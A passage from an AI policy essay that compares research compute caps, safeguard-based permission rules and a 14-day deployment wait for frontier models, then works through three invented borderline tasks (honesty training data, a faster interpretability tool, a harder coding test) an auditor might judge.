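- If the cap covers all research but reserves 10 units for safety, relabelling could gain the company at most those 10 units.

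The last option still requires a line between safety and capabilities work, but a badly drawn line would do less damage. It also relies on regulators knowing how much safety research a company needs.

A company could evade any of these caps by renting computers through a partner or by running research jobs on machines it reports as serving customers. A fixed cap, like the limits in the MIRI draft, would also weaken as methods improved, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

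Outsiders can't yet routinely measure how companies divide their computing power. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) includes such assessments in its list of technical groundwork still needed for a pause. An auditor could compare a company's total computing power with its chip purchases and electricity use, but would need internal records to find out which computing jobs were research.

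### Permission to proceed when safeguards are adequate

Under a safeguard-based rule, a company may train or use a more capable model only if its protections are strong enough for the new capabilities. Companies already do this voluntarily to some extent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published policies on testing for severe risks and protecting against them.

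In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposed making similar duties compulsory. Developers would test for risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research, show how they had reduced those risks, and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results.

Requiring permission gives a company a commercial reason to do safety research and improve its safeguards, since it can't proceed without them. A waiting period doesn't, because it ends on a set date even if nobody has done any safety work.

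It also regulates models instead of kinds of research, so most safety researchers wouldn't need to prove that their work qualified for an exemption unless the agency blocked a model. If the agency barred all internal use of that model, nobody could study and fix the fault. If it allowed "safety work" on the model, it would have to define that term, which is also a problem for Anthropic's 14-day rule. If it stopped training before the model existed, researchers would have to work on the previous one.

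The hardest part is deciding whether safeguards are adequate. Lifland thinks disputes over this are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he still wants governments to have the power to block a model. The AI Futures Project thinks giving permission based on safeguards is, for now, the wrong way to set the pace of capabilities work.

A company that judges itself can change the standard. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi described the company's 2026 policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can revise it at any time and it depends mainly on trust. Outside review doesn't completely solve this, because someone has to choose the reviewers and decide what a company must tell them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi claims that Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy California's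 law and kept another as its real policy.

Much also depends on when the government can step in. According to techtrenches.dev, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Poor safeguards alone might not have met that test. Amodei's November proposal would give the government broader power to block models.

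### Three borderline tasks

Suppose staff at Anthropic want to use a new frontier model for three jobs on the third day of its 14-day wait. For each job, an outside auditor would need to see what staff asked the model to do, what it produced and where the output went. The verdicts below apply the rule's wording to these invented cases.

#### Better training data for honesty

A rule that slows capabilities work should still allow a model to write examples that teach future models to admit when they don't know something, because the aim is alignment.

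However, the examples will help to train a more capable successor, and they may teach it more than honesty. An example in which a model admits that it can't solve a maths problem teaches honesty, but if the example then gives the full solution, it also teaches maths.

The auditor should read a sample of the data and ask for an experiment with two copies of a small model, one trained on the data and one not. If the data raised the honesty score by 12 points and the maths score by 0.3, the team could go ahead. If it raised the maths score by 6 points, the team should remove the solutions or wait. The company and the auditor would have to agree in advance on how large a side effect to accept, and an experiment on a small model might not show every effect the data would have on a large one.

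#### A faster interpretability tool

The model would rewrite a program researchers use to examine the inside of a neural network, cutting an analysis from a day to an hour. Whether the rule should allow this depends on where the extra speed comes from.

The rule should allow the new program if it stores its measurements more efficiently or skips parts of the network that don't matter for the question, because those changes mainly help interpretability researchers. If the program makes the network itself run faster, the rule should forbid it during the wait, because engineers could use the same code to train and run other models more cheaply. That is capabilities work, and making chip calculations more efficient is one of Amodei's examples of AI improving AI.

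The auditor would need the old and new code, a breakdown of where the time savings came from, and a record of which other projects later used the code. This could be a problem for METR, which can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models and so might not be able to tell whether a faster calculation would be useful elsewhere.

#### A harder coding test

The model would write difficult programming problems and automatic checks for the answers. The rule should forbid this by default, because developers can train a model on the problems with reinforcement learning, using the checks to assign the reward. Even if they never train on the problems, they can use the scores to choose the training method that produces the model best at programming.

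The rule should allow the test if evaluators use it to answer a specific safety question, such as whether a model can carry out AI research without help. The auditor would want a written statement of which safety decision depends on the score. The evaluators would have to keep the test problems away from the training teams and have access records to prove it. They also shouldn't give the training teams detailed scores, because the teams could use those to work out what to improve.

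When the auditor can't decide, the staff can use the previous model or wait until day 15, so refusing a doubtful request under a 14-day rule does little harm to safety research. Under a 90-day rule, a refusal could make safety researchers miss a whole generation of models. They would then have a stronger case for a generous exemption, but capabilities researchers would also have more to gain from abusing it.
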